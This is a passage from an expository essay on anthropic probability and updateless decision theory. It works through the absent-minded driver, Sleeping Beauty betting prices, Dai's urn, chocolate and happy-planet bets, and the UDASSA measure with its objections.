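because at the first exit the driver returns to W with probability 2/3 and otherwise gets nothing, while the second exit is worth 4 − 3 × 2/3 = 2. The solution is W = 4/3, exactly the value from the bar, even though the calculation uses the credence of 3/5.

In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry separate the credence from the decision by considering a passenger who has no control over the car. The passenger faces the same two exits, and the car continues with probability 1/2 at each. Before the trip, the passenger assigns probability 1/4 to driving past both. At an exit, the passenger assigns 2/3 to its being the first, and so 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 to driving past both. The probability has risen although the passenger was certain before the trip that they would reach an exit.

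The passenger doesn't lose money by this, even though it looks incoherent. Suppose someone offers a $30 ticket before the trip and again at each exit, and each ticket pays $100 if the car passes both exits. A ticket bought before the trip loses $5 on average. A passenger who buys only at the exits makes $5 per trip on average, because they always have two tickets when the tickets pay and sometimes have only one when they don't.

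A later commenter on Dai's post rejected the credence on other grounds, arguing that an event must be either true or false of each complete run of an experiment. "I am at the first exit and not the second" is true at one moment of a long trip and false at another, so on this view it isn't an event and has no probability. The driver can say only "I am at one of the exits", which has probability 1. This removes the conflict between the driver's reasoning at the bar and on the road, but only by limiting probabilities to claims about whole trips, and a driver who wonders which exit he is at isn't asking about the whole trip.

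### What the driver expects to see

In Dai's version with the sign, which the driver reads after choosing and forgets before the next exit, the credence in seeing "first exit" equals the location credence. It is 3/5 if the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3, 1/2 if they always continue, and 1 if they always leave. (Counting by trips instead gives 1 − p/2, where p is the probability of continuing, so the values are 2/3, 1/2 and 1.) So someone's belief about what they are about to see can depend on their own policy, including what it prescribes at a moment they can't tell apart from the present.

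A driver who needed this credence to choose a policy, and the policy to form the credence, would be reasoning in a circle. Another commenter suggested avoiding this by deciding how to drive first and then calculating the probability. An updateless agent can do so because it finds p = 2/3 without asking where it is. Given a rule for counting, it can then work out what to expect on the sign. Many ordinary beliefs depend on decisions in the same way. What I expect to see tomorrow depends on where I decide to go, and nobody concludes from this that I can't have expectations about tomorrow. The driver's case is unusual because the credence can't help with the decision that determines it, since the driver can calculate it only after deciding.

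cousin_it drew a more sweeping conclusion. Whenever an agent has some chance of returning to its present state of mind, and that chance depends on what it does now, its credences about which occasion this is depend on a choice it has yet to make. He thought such credences were unusable for making decisions. Since much of the case for Bayesian probability rests on its role in decisions, he suggested that it might be only an approximation to the correct theory of uncertainty.

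He also devised a variant directly about what the agent will see. On each of ten days, a participant chooses between a red and a blue envelope, one of which holds $1,000, and keeps what is inside. A pill each morning makes the participant forget the earlier days. On the first day, the money has a 60% chance of being in the red envelope. On every later day, it is in the colour the participant didn't pick on the first day.

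Someone who always picks red makes $600 on average, and so on any given day has a 6% chance of finding money. The blue envelope has it with probability 94%. But switching to a policy of always picking blue reduces the average to $400, because the money is then nearly always in the red one. Tossing a fair coin each day makes $5,000 on average and raises the chance of finding money to 50%. (The very best policy picks red with probability 91/180, slightly more than half.)

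Every run of this experiment lasts exactly ten days, so counting by worlds and counting by instances give the same credences. The dependence on policy is therefore separate from the dispute over how to count, which led to the different credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in the two-colour example.

One reader objected that the driver can make good use of location credences. The credence for the second exit divided by the credence for the first is p, so the driver can look for the ratio that maximises 4p − 3p². cousin_it answered that, for any problem he can already solve, he can write a function that takes the phase of the moon and returns the right answer. The reader replied that the ratio, unlike the moon's phase, is connected to the strategy. This is true, but the driver still finds the best plan first and gets the credences from it.

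### Whether world weights have the same problem

UDT also chooses by adding up values multiplied by weights, and the agent is supposed to have these weights before it decides. cousin_it asked whether weights on whole worlds might also depend on the decision. A commenter replied that UDT identifies the agent with a single abstract algorithm, no matter how many places it runs in, so the agent is uncertain only about how the algorithm's output affects the histories of the worlds. cousin_it thought this was a fair point but wasn't completely convinced.

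The worry doesn't arise in the driver's problem, at least, because there is one world-program with a fixed weight, and the policy determines how likely each ending is. A participant in the discussion of *Approaching Logical Probability* made the same distinction, saying that when outcomes depend on the agent's strategy, the probability of an outcome given a single action may not belong in the decision, but the probability of an outcome given a strategy still does. UDT1.1 uses the second kind of probability.

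cousin_it's exchange with the commenter turned to a different way in which an agent's beliefs can interfere with its choice. An agent that can work out in advance what it will do may reason badly about the options it is sure not to take. The commenter considered this a problem of logical uncertainty, because it concerns what the algorithm returns. It would arise even for an agent that knew exactly where it was.

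## Defining a credence by the bets the agent would accept

UDT gives the agent in the two-colour example no credence in red, but it does specify which bets on red the agent should accept. One way to supply a credence is to define it by the agent's choices. The agent's credence in a future observation could be the price at which it would be equally happy to buy or decline a ticket that pays 1 if the observation occurs, or the number it would report under its best policy if someone scored its reports for accuracy.

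Measuring belief by betting prices is a much older idea than UDT. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes it as the classical method and illustrates it with a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow. For someone whose degree of belief in rain is x, the bet is worth £x on average, so they should pay at most £x for it.

The method works for an updateless agent in the earlier example with a fair coin and a two-headed one. The ticket there pays $90 if the coin is two-headed. A policy of paying c for it after heads has an average profit of

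1/4 × (−c) + 1/2 × (90 − c) = 45 − 3c/4

which is positive for any price below $60. Dividing 60 by 90 gives 2/3, the ordinary credence after seeing heads.

### Dai's urn

Dai's example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* uses a score instead of a price. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent reports a probability r that the ball will be red. The agent scores log₂ r if the ball is red and log₂(1 − r) if it is white, so the score is never above zero. A report of 1/2 always scores −1. A report of 1/4 scores −2 if the ball is red and about −0.4 if it is white, and a report of 0 scores negative infinity if the ball is red.

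The agent's input is the list of colours drawn so far. The ten balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 equally weighted orders, and the agent wants the policy with the highest average score over all of them.

Consider its report after a single red ball. Half of the orders, 1,814,400, begin with red. The next ball is red in 806,400 of these and white in the other 1,008,000, so the report contributes

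806,400 × log₂ r + 1,008,000 × log₂(1 − r)

to the total. An expression of the form a × log r + b × log(1 − r) is highest at r = a/(a + b), because its slope, which is proportional to a/r − b/(1 − r), is zero there. The best report is therefore 806,400/1,814,400 = 4/9, which is the share of red among the nine balls left. The orders that begin with white keep their full weight. They are missing from the expression only because the agent never gives this particular report in them. The same reasoning applies to every other list of colours, so the best policy always reports the share of red balls left in the urn.

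Dai gives a sample run in which the colours are red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then three whites. The agent reports 5/10, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 3/6, 2/5, 1/4 and then 0 three times, for a total score of −7.98. Any other order would have produced the same total, because the probabilities this policy gives to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252, where 252 is the number of possible colour sequences. An agent that reported 1/2 every time would score −10.

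The agent can also find roughly the right policy by trial and error, without any prior opinion about the next ball. It generates a random table of reports, calculates the average score the table would earn, and repeats this many times.

The urn example works well because no order of draws contains the same list of colours twice. When an input occurs at most once in each world, the best report is the total weight of the worlds where red follows the input, divided by the total weight of the worlds where the input occurs. This is the ordinary conditional probability of red given the input. A bet priced in money gives the same number if the agent's utility is proportional to its winnings.

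### Adding scores or averaging them

In the two-colour example, all ten instances of X must give the same report r. The one in world A (weight 0.9) goes on to see red and scores log r, while each of the nine in world B (weight 0.1) goes on to see blue and scores log(1 − r). The agent must decide how much the nine scores in world B are worth together.

If it adds them up, it maximises

0.9 × log r + 0.1 × 9 × log(1 − r)

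and reports 0.5, the figure that SIA gives. If it averages the scores within each world, the 9 drops out of the formula and it reports 0.9, the figure from counting by worlds. In general, if the nine scores together count as much as k single scores, the best report is

r = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1k)

An agent that cares about nine scores only as much as about three would report 0.75. An agent that doesn't care what happens in world B has k = 0 and reports 1, even though it gives world B a weight of 0.1.

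A different scoring rule doesn't help. If the agent pays a penalty equal to the square of its error, it minimises 0.9 × (1 − r)² + 0.1 × k × r², which gives the same formula. A ticket that pays $1 on red gives it too, because the agent breaks even at a price c where 0.9 × (1 − c) = 0.1 × k × c.

Asking which report is accurate in the long run doesn't settle the value of k, because accuracy can be counted per occasion or per run. If someone runs the set-up a thousand times, world A should come up about 900 times and world B about 100 times. Red then follows X on about 900 occasions, and blue follows it on about 100 × 9 = 900 occasions. A report of 0.5 matches the frequency per occasion, while 0.9 matches the frequency per run. Armstrong finds the same ambiguity in Sleeping Beauty. A well-calibrated person who assigns 1/2 to something expects to be wrong half the time, but this could mean half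 of the times they make an estimate or half of the trials.

The report therefore combines the weight the agent gives to each world with the value it places on its copies' results, and someone who hears "0.75" can't separate the two. The agent may have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and count nine copies' scores as three, or it may have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and average the scores.

### What Beauty would pay for a coupon

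Armstrong builds anthropic decision theory, a version of updateless reasoning for problems with copies, around this dependence on values. ("Anthropic" reasoning takes one's own existence into account.) The agent works out the right decision without first settling on a credence about its own location. It uses only the probability an outsider would assign to each world, its utility function, and the fact that identical copies make the same decision.

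Every time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and wants to know the highest price worth paying. Suppose first that she cares only about some cause outside herself, and that every pound helps it equally. On Sunday, she can see that a policy of paying £x would lose £x after heads and make a profit of £(1 − x) twice after tails. The average gain is

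1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she wants to buy at any price below £2/3. This is also what a Beauty who used SIA would seem to owe, since SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3.

To get from this plan to a decision on Monday, Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit herself to a later decision, unless her later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Beauty can therefore commit herself on Sunday to a decision for both days, but on Monday she can't commit herself to a decision for Tuesday, because she won't remember the commitment.

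This doesn't cover a variant in which no Beauty exists on Sunday and a machine creates one or two copies of her, depending on the coin. For this case, Armstrong adds the principle that identical agents who face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide alike whatever their history. He supports this by imagining a Beauty who has also forgotten everything before Monday. Someone offers to sell her those memories back, just long enough for her to decide about the coupon. It seems she shouldn't pay, since nothing in them would change her decision.

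Selfish copies need a further principle because each wants the money for herself. Armstrong proposes that agents should make the same decisions in any two situations where the same combinations of decisions are possible and each combination gives each agent the same utility in both. He accepts that a causal decision theorist could object, because the principle treats the copies' decisions as linked even though neither causes the other.

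Selfishness itself turns out to have two versions. In the variant with the machine, call the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Heads creates one of them at random and tails creates both. Sleeping Beauty may care only about the particular body that is hers, and so be indifferent to a heads world that contains only Snow White. Or she may regard whoever exists after heads as herself, since that person is psychologically identical to her, while still not caring about the other copy after tails. With these two versions, the theory gives the following prices:

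| What Beauty cares about | Average value of buying at £x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| An outside cause | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| The total welfare of her copies | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, identified by her body | 1/2 − 3x/4 | £2/3 |
| Herself, identified by her psychology | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |

Beauties who would pay £2/3 act as if they used SIA, and those who would pay only £1/2 act as if they used SSA. Both groups agree that the coin is fair and that tails leads to two awakenings.

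The parallel with SSA extends to its reference class. Suppose Beauty cares about average welfare in a population that also includes n people who take no part in the experiment. After heads the loss of x is spread over n + 1 people, and after tails the profit of 2(1 − x) is spread over n + 2. She breaks even at

x = 2(n + 1)/(3n + 4)

This price is £1/2 if there are no others, about £0.57 if there is one and about £0.65 if there are ten, and it approaches £2/3 as the population grows. SSA assigns the same number to the probability of tails if its reference class includes those n people. The probability of 0.08 for red in the two-colour example, which came from adding 99 bystanders to world A, is likewise the price an agent would pay if it cared about average welfare and counted the bystanders. The choice of who counts as an observer, which looked arbitrary, becomes a choice about whose welfare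 to include in the average.

The gap between these prices can be enormous. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, physicists are about to test whether the universe is small or vastly larger, and a presumptuous philosopher tells them that SIA has already settled the matter. In Armstrong's version, the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains a trillion trillion, and the physics otherwise favours neither. A selfish philosopher who acts like SSA will bet on the large universe only at even odds. One who cares about the total welfare of all the copies will accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because if the universe is large, a trillion trillion people win the bet. If the odds define the credence, two people with the same evidence and the same theory of physics can differ by a factor of a trillion trillion in their odds on the size of the universe, only because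 one of them cares about the other copies' welfare.

Inferring an agent's credences from the prices it would pay can give wrong answers even when no copies are involved. Armstrong considers an agent that values average welfare and must choose between two £1 coupons. One pays if humanity survives a certain danger, and the other pays if some unrelated event occurs. Both events have probability 1/2. Suppose survival would raise the total number of humans who ever live from 100 billion to a trillion. A pound adds a tenth as much to the average in the larger population, so the coupon on the unrelated event is worth 5.5 times as much as the coupon on survival. An observer who inferred credences from prices would conclude that the agent expected humanity to die out. Armstrong describes the difference in value as a quirk of the agent's preferences.

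Philosophers have tried to choose between SIA and SSA by showing that one of them leads Beauty to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Armstrong replies that these arguments depend on an assumption about how much each copy values the others' winnings. He considers their failure to decide between the two rules one of the strongest reasons to think probability is the wrong tool here. The table supports only a weaker conclusion, that we can't tell from prices alone whether Beauty has a credence of 1/2 or 1/3. This rules out her having either only if a credence is nothing more than a disposition to bet.

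### Bets in chocolate and distant planets

*Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi 2026) comes close to that view of credences and explains even anticipation in terms of bets. Anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences, which is useful if the event happens and a waste if it doesn't. Being surprised means losing such a bet. This would turn the question of what an agent expects to see next into one about how it should use its time, which UDT can answer. But the answer again depends on how the agent values its copies. In the two-colour example, an agent that adds up the benefits to its instances finds it equally worthwhile to prepare for red and for blue, while one that averages them prepares for red.

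Money is a poor prize for such bets because its value often depends on the event in question. Someone may prefer a bet that pays $1 if there is no hyperinflation to one that pays $10 if there is, even if they think hyperinflation is quite likely, because $10 would then buy very little. Matolcsi therefore tries bets with experiences as prizes. Each time Beauty wakes, she chooses between two bets that would give her a piece of chocolate. One wins if the coin landed heads, and the other wins if an independent random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Her credence in heads is the p at which she is indifferent between them.

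If she always bets on heads, she eats one piece with probability 1/2 and otherwise none. If she always bets on the generator, she has one chance of p after heads and two chances of p after tails. Suppose that eating a second piece after forgetting the first is worth just as much as the first. Then she is indifferent when

1/2 × p + 1/2 × 2p = 1/2

which gives p = 1/3. Now suppose that a forgotten repetition adds nothing. What matters after tails is the chance of eating at least one piece, 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², and she is indifferent when

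1/2 × p + 1/2 × (2p − p²) = 1/2

This simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0, so p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If the second piece is worth half as much as the first, p is 3 − √7, or about 0.354. Matolcsi thinks the second piece is worth something but less than the first, and so gets a credence between 0.333 and 0.382. The credence therefore depends on how much the agent values a second piece, which is odd for a belief about a coin.

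The range is narrow only because Beauty wakes at most twice. In the two-colour example, the same bet on red gives a credence of 0.5 if identical pieces of chocolate add up across copies, and about 0.89 if they all count as one piece.

The answer also depends on how often the generator produces a number. Beauty gets 0.382 rather than 1/2 because the generator produces a new number at each awakening, which gives her two chances after tails. If it produced one number for the whole experiment, a Beauty who saw no value in repetition would be indifferent at p = 1/2, even though her tastes and her opinion of the coin were unchanged.

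Matolcsi's last attempt is a bet whose prize is a new happy planet far away, which the agent values for its own sake and which nothing on Earth affects. Each awakening can add another planet, and two happy planets are presumably twice as good as one, so Beauty's credence in heads is again 1/3. Matolcsi finds this the cleanest definition but doesn't think it works for every question. If someone bets on whether they are in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet should appear inside the simulation or outside it. If they bet on how many alien civilisations exist, one more happy planet may be worth less in a universe that already has many.

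The definition has a further weakness, which shows up in Sleeping Beauty itself. It gives 1/3 because the experimenters settle a separate bet for each awakening. If they instead settled one bet per experiment, choosing at random which awakening's answer to use, Beauty could gain at most one planet whichever way the coin fell, and she would be indifferent at 1/2. She values planets the same way in both cases. So even when the prize has a stable value, the definition doesn't give a single credence until someone decides how often to settle the bet, which is the old question of whether to count by awakenings or by experiments.

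Matolcsi concludes that probabilities are useful for everyday questions such as whether it will rain, but that for questions about copies and simulations one should ask what the bet or decision is. A commenter on the post objected that winning hypothetical bets is a different idea from measuring how likely something is, even where both lead to the same numbers. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* similarly rejects the premise that beliefs are reasonable only because of the actions they lead to. Armstrong, by contrast, extended the betting approach to anticipation in *Subjective anticipation as a decision process* (2011), which also uses chocolate as the reward, and concluded that anticipation belongs in the utility function.

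### An argument for one answer whatever the agent values

In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, the LessWrong contributor AlephNeil argued in 2010 that credences about instances don't depend on the utility function. AlephNeil conceded that in a case like the absent-minded driver's, these credences may be undefined until the agent has settled on a strategy. Once it has, AlephNeil argued, a standard way to calculate them is to give every instance a random number as part of its input, so that no two instances in a world are likely to share an input, and then update in the usual way.

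For Beauty, the random number could be the exact time at which she wakes. AlephNeil also gives a simpler version. A calendar in her room shows one of two symbols, α or β. One stands for Monday and the other for Tuesday, but a separate coin toss has determined which is which. Combined with the original toss, this makes four equally likely worlds:

| α stands for | Original coin | Does Beauty ever see α? |
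|---|---|---|
| Monday | Heads | Yes, on Monday |
| Monday | Tails | Yes, on Monday |
| Tuesday | Heads | No |
| Tuesday | Tails | Yes, on Tuesday |

Suppose she wakes and sees α. This rules out the third world, and each of the other three contains exactly one awakening with α. She therefore gives each of those three a probability of 1/3, so her credence in heads is also 1/3. By symmetry, she gets the same answer if she sees β, and neither calculation depends on her taste in chocolate.

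The calendar doesn't change what a Beauty who averages will pay, even though each input now occurs at most once per world, as in the urn problem. In each tails world, she also wakes on the day marked β, so the result of her bet on α makes up only half of that world's average. The two tails worlds therefore count for 1/4 × 1/2 each, or 1/4 together, which equals the weight of the one heads world where she sees α. She still breaks even at £1/2 for a coupon on tails. In the urn problem, averaging would have made no difference to the bets, because every order contained ten draws and every world's score would have been divided by the same number.

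A defender of SSA would not accept the 1/3 either. Under SSA, a Beauty in a tails world had only a 1/2 chance of being the one who sees α, since she might have been the one who sees β, so seeing α leaves her credence in heads at 1/2. AlephNeil's method avoids this step by treating the evidence as "α appears at one of my awakenings" rather than "α appears at this awakening, which could have been another", a choice on which SIA and SSA disagree.

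Challenged in the comments, AlephNeil acknowledged that a different recipe gives 1/2. It picks a random course of events that contains at least one awakening, then a random awakening within it. AlephNeil had no absolute justification for preferring the other method, except that it solves an elegant decision problem. In that problem, every instance reports how likely it is to be each of the possible instances and pays a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The agent tries to keep the sum of these penalties as low as possible. Beauty then maximises

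1/2 × log h + 1/2 × (log m + log t)

where h, m and t are her credences in the heads awakening and the two tails awakenings. The three logarithms have equal weight, so each credence should be 1/3. If she averaged the two penalties after tails, the answer would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, exactly as SSA has it. The justification for an answer that was supposed to be independent of the utility function is thus a particular utility function, one that adds up the penalties of different instances.

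A participant in the same discussion replied that probability can be defined without mentioning decisions, but that it is useful as half of decision theory, where combining it with utilities leads to the right choices. When an agent has copies, the probabilities that lead to the right choices depend on its preferences more than usual.

### A credence that varies with the stakes

The AI researcher Richard Ngo took this dependence further in an exchange with Dai in 2024. Suppose two copies, A and B, are each offered the same bet on whether they are A. An updateless agent would assign each copy a measure, a weighting that need not be anyone's belief, and multiply it by how much money is worth to that copy. Ngo pointed out that the agent could get the same result by treating its probability of being each copy as proportional to the value of money to that copy, then maximising its expected winnings.

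Suppose both copies have the same measure and a dollar is worth three times as much to A as to B. For a ticket that pays $1 to A, the agent breaks even at a price c where 3 × (1 − c) = c, so c = 3/4. Under Ngo's proposal, its credence in being A would be 3/4. Ngo called the idea weird and unjustified, but he liked its implication that people should expect to find themselves where money can do an unusual amount of good, because he thought they actually do.

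Dai objected that the credence would then depend on the kind of bet. If an hour of free time is worth the same to both copies, a bet for time gives 1/2 where the bet for money gave 3/4, and the proposal doesn't specify which is the agent's real credence. Dai also asked what the credence would be when someone is only thinking about a philosophical problem and has no decision to make. He considered whether it might change from moment to moment with whatever decision the agent has in mind, but this gives no value when the agent has no decision in mind. One could use a hypothetical bet instead, as Matolcsi does with happy planets, but different hypothetical bets give different answers, and the question the person is thinking about gives no basis for choosing among them.

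Ngo replied that credences about location already depend on what one observes, including offers of bets. If blue carpets are twice as common in one world as in another, someone who opens their eyes and sees a blue carpet should raise their credence that they are in the first world. Hearing that a bet is for money rather than time might have a similar effect.

In Ngo's example both copies receive the same offer, so the offer isn't evidence about which copy the agent is. The 3/4 comes entirely from what money is worth to each copy. An offer would be evidence if, for instance, experimenters made money bets to A three times as often as to B. Receiving one would then raise an agent's credence in being A from 1/2 to 3/4. If experimenters instead offer both bets at once, the agent makes a single observation, that it has received two offers, yet it would give 3/4 of a dollar for one ticket and only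 half an hour for the other. If prices define credences, it has two credences in being A at the same moment and on the same evidence.

Ngo presented the idea as the only way he could see to reconcile anticipation with UDT, and did not claim to have a justification. Dai thought it was incomplete even for that purpose, because it addresses what one should expect to see unconditionally but not what one should expect to see next, given what one sees now.

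## Defining a credence by a measure over observations

Bets and scores don't give the agent a single credence in red, because the price it will pay depends on how it values its copies. Another approach gives every observation a weight that depends only on how easily a computer program could produce it. Dai proposed this in the late 1990s on the everything-list, his mailing list for discussing the hypothesis that all possible worlds exist. The proposal's name, UDASSA, combines "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". According to *UDASSA*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's wiki, the AI researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

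### Weighing an observation by its programs

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it receives the right program, which is a string of 0s and 1s. If someone chooses each digit by tossing a fair coin, the chance of producing a particular program of L digits is 2^(−L), which is 1/8 for three digits and 1/1024 for ten.

The measure of a string x is the chance that a random program makes the machine output x:

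m(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p))

The sum runs over every program p that outputs x, and L(p) is the length of p in bits. If three programs output x, with lengths of 10, 12 and 12 bits, the measure of x is 1/1024 + 1/4096 + 1/4096, or about 0.0015. The shortest program contributes two thirds of this. Each program must mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. Otherwise the measures of all strings could add up to more than 1.

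This weighting is the universal distribution, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s as a starting point for predicting data. It gives more weight to strings with a pattern. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing a million random digits generally takes a program that contains them all, so their measure is around 2^(−1,000,000).

UDASSA applies the same weighting to experience. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* divides a person's conscious life into observer-moments, each so short that nothing perceptible changes during it. In principle, one could scan a brain at such a moment and record the result as a bit string, which has a measure. Under the self-selection assumption, people should think of their present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with probabilities given by the measure. This yields an unconditional expectation, since it compares one's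 present input with every other input that anyone has anywhere.

Finney also states the principle more loosely, saying that one is more likely to be an information object of high measure. He admits that this seems to allow one to be a table or the number 3, and suggests comparing only objects similar to us in nature and complexity. Choosing which objects to compare is much like choosing a reference class in SSA.

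### A world and a pointer

A program that contains an observation digit by digit would probably need billions of bits to describe a brain state. Finney suspects that most of the measure of observers like us comes from shorter programs with two parts. The first part generates a world from its laws and starting conditions, and the second, a pointer, picks out an observer in that world and outputs what the observer experiences. Picking out one brain-sized region of the visible universe takes only about 300 bits.

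If the description of the world takes w bits and the pointer takes l bits, the program contributes 2^(−(w + l)) to the observation's measure. Suppose w is 100 and the pointer to a certain person takes 10 bits, so the contribution is 2^(−110). If the person is then copied and each of the two has a separate 10-bit pointer, the total is 2 × 2^(−110), double the original measure. But a pointer may take 10 bits to find the pair and one more to choose between them, in which case the total is still 2 × 2^(−111) = 2^(−110), split equally between the two.

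Finney thinks that even exact copies add measure. *UDASSA* works through Sleeping Beauty without settling the question. If the pointers to the three possible awakenings are equally long, heads gets 1/3. If one bit selects the coin's result and tails then needs a second bit to select the day, heads gets 1/2 and each tails awakening gets 1/4. The answer in the two-colour example also depends on the pointers. Red gets 0.5 if each of the nine instances in world B has as short a pointer as the one in world A, and 0.9 if the nine share the measure of one such pointer.

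A further difficulty in the notes is that Beauty's experience is the same at every awakening, so all three awakenings are a single string with a single measure, which doesn't give her a probability for heads. One can still split the sum over programs into those that lead through a heads world and those that lead through a tails world, then compare the totals. But this adds an interpretation to UDASSA, which by itself only compares her experience with other experiences.

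### Identical people with unequal measure

Pointers to two people in the same situation can differ in length. Suppose a world contains identical people in numbered rooms, and the shortest pointer to each of them gives the room number. The number has to mark its own end, and one way to do this is to write it in binary and put a zero in front for every digit after the first:

| Room | Code | Length in bits | Measure relative to the whole group |
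|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 010 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 011 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 00100 | 5 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 0001010 | 7 | 1/128 |

Room 1 has a share of 1/2, rooms 2 and 3 together have 1/4, rooms 4 to 7 together have 1/8, and so on, so the total is exactly 1 even if there are infinitely many rooms. Neither SIA nor SSA can divide a credence equally among infinitely many people, because equal positive shares, however small, would add up to more than 1. UDASSA does not require equal shares, so it can assign a positive share to each person and keep the total at 1.

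Unequal shares also make Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher less confident in the larger universe. With this code, a universe containing one philosopher gets 1/2 and a universe containing a trillion trillion gets almost 1. The philosopher should therefore favour the larger universe by about two to one, rather than by the trillion trillion to one that SIA implies.

A similar argument deals with Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance from scattered matter long after the stars have burned out. Given unlimited time, there would be infinitely many with any given input, and anyone who counted instances would conclude they were almost certainly one of these brains. A pointer that gives the date of such a brain is enormously long. A shorter pointer could specify an ordinary brain and then the next exact match. If specifying the next match adds 20 bits, the Boltzmann brain still has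 only about a millionth of the ordinary brain's measure.

The drawback of these results is that the person in room 1 has 64 times the measure of the person in room 10, although they differ only in the number on the door. Suppose two identical people wake in rooms 1 and 2, one in each. By the code above, each should be 80% confident of being in room 1. A bet that wins $1 in room 1 and loses $2 in room 2 then looks worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = $0.40 to each of them. Both accept it, and together they lose $1 every time.

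Real pointers are unlikely to use room numbers, but nobody knows what they would use. The shortest one might depend on a nearby landmark, or it might pick at random from all of a world's observers, in which case UDASSA would work like SSA. The division into a world and a pointer is also a conjecture, since a shorter program might use some of the same bits for both purposes. Without knowing the shortest programs, one can't tell what UDASSA implies for even the simplest cases with copies.

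Finney (2005) derived several predictions in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*. The laws of physics should fit into a fairly simple program, and the universe should not be much bigger than human life requires. There should not be vastly more people in the whole future than are alive today. Anyone who found they were a miniaturised or greatly accelerated mind should be surprised, unless such minds were much more numerous than other minds, because something small and brief is harder to locate.

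Finney also reported a problem that Dai had found. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe. A pointer to one branch must specify an astronomical number of results, so it has almost no measure. One possible solution, which Finney considered strange but possible, is that the same observers exist in a large proportion of the branches, so that the tiny contributions from each branch add up. Another is that the universe has only one branch and a short program produces its apparent randomness, in which case everything that has happened was settled from the start.

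### The ten-sided die

In *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), Dai used a thought experiment to explain why he had abandoned UDASSA. A mad scientist has uploaded the subject's brain to an inescapable computer. He throws a fair die with sides numbered 0 to 9, and if it shows 0, he makes 90 copies of the subject. He then asks the subject to guess whether the die shows 0, and he will support the subject's family if the guess is right. If there are copies, all 91 subjects run identically and must give the same answer.

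If the ten results are treated as ten equally weighted worlds, there are 91 instances of the subject in the world with 0 and one in each of the other nine, so counting instances gives 0 a probability of 91/100 = 0.91. But answering "0" supports the family in only one world, while answering "not 0" supports it in nine. Dai would answer "not 0", because the number of copies doesn't affect what happens to the family. The choice depends on the measure of the outcomes the subject cares about, not on the subject's own measure. Dai thought people find the subject's measure relevant because nobody has yet been able to copy minds, and without copying the two measures are always proportional.

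Stathis Papaioannou, a participant in the discussion, noted that the problem would change if the scientist copied the family too or if the subject wanted a reward for himself. With a separate prize for each copy, "0" would win 91 prizes in one world and "not 0" would win one prize in each of nine worlds.

Finney replied that the figure of 0.91 could be right even though the subject should ignore it when answering. He imagined letting the copies run for hours or days until they had become different people. There would then be 91 people in one case and one person in each of the others, and it would be compelling to think that one was in the larger group. Someone who wanted to help the family would still answer "not 0". Dai agreed on both points and asked why anyone should bother with a probability they end up ignoring, when thinking directly about the measure of outcomes always leads to the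 right choice.

The same reply came up when Dai republished the argument on LessWrong in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. One commenter observed that the family gets paid once per world, not once per copy. Another suggested that the subject and the family can have different probabilities. The family should expect 0 with probability 0.1, because nobody copies the family.

The reply rebuts the claim that 0.91 is false. If the scientist reveals the die a minute after the subject answers, the subject can wonder what it will show. That question is different from how best to help the family, and the bet doesn't settle it. Dai's argument does show that the subject doesn't need the figure to choose. The subject could recover the right answer by dividing each world's probability by the number of instances in it, which gives 0.91/91 = 0.01 for the world with 0 and 0.01 for each of the others, but this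 only reverses the step that produced 0.91.

A different objection is that UDASSA may not give 0.91. A commenter on the republished post pointed out that a program needs an extra log₂(90) bits, about 6.5, to specify one of 90 clones. Each clone then has 1/90 of an uncopied person's measure, so the clones together have as much as one person. If the original can still be specified without the extra bits, the world with 0 has the measure of two people and the other worlds have that of nine in total, so the probability of 0 is 2/11, or about 0.18. If the original and the clones together have only one person's measure, the probability is 0.1, which agrees with the bet.

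Whether the pointer needs those bits depends on how it works. If it gives coordinates in space, a copy at a separate location may take no more bits to find than the original, and copying then adds measure. If it locates the subject and then specifies which copy, the extra bits cancel most or all of the gain in measure. Another commenter conceded that even in the second case, Dai could restore the conflict by choosing a method of copying that does increase the subject's measure.

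### Which machine measures the programs

There are infinitely many universal Turing machines, and each gives its own measure. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), Dai objected that nobody knows what would make one machine the right one, or even what a justification would look like.

The usual answer is that the measures can differ by at most a constant factor. One universal machine can run another's programs if it first receives a translator, a fixed program that makes it imitate the other machine. If the translator takes 100 bits, every string's measure on the first machine is at least 2^(−100) times its measure on the second. This may be good enough for predicting a long series of data, because predictions based on different machines almost surely converge as the data accumulate.

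The answer is weaker for someone with only one observation to explain. A factor of 2^100 is about 10^30, enough to reverse any ordinary comparison. Finney worried that one machine might make heads more likely and another tails, although people seem to experience definite probabilities. He hoped that one machine would turn out to be the natural unit, with all others as variations on it, but acknowledged that this was relatively unlikely.

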